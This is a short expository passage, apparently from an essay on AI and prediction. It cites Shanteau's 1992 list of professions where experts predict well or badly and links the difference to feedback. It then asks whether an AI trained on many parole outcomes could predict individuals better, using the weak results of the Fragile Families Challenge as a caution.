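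The part of Sotala's article most relevant to predicting individuals is a 1992 list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters and chess masters are among those who perform well, while those who perform badly include parole officers, court judges, clinical psychologists and people who select staff, all of whom have to judge what particular people will do. The psychologist James Shanteau, who drew up the list, attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who rejects a job applicant never learns how that person would have performed.

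This suggests that human experts may be further from the limit when they predict individuals than when they predict world events. An AI could learn from what happened to millions of people on parole, far more than any parole officer sees. It is uncertain how much that would help, because the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge also learned from past outcomes, though for only 2,100 families, and still predicted poorly.
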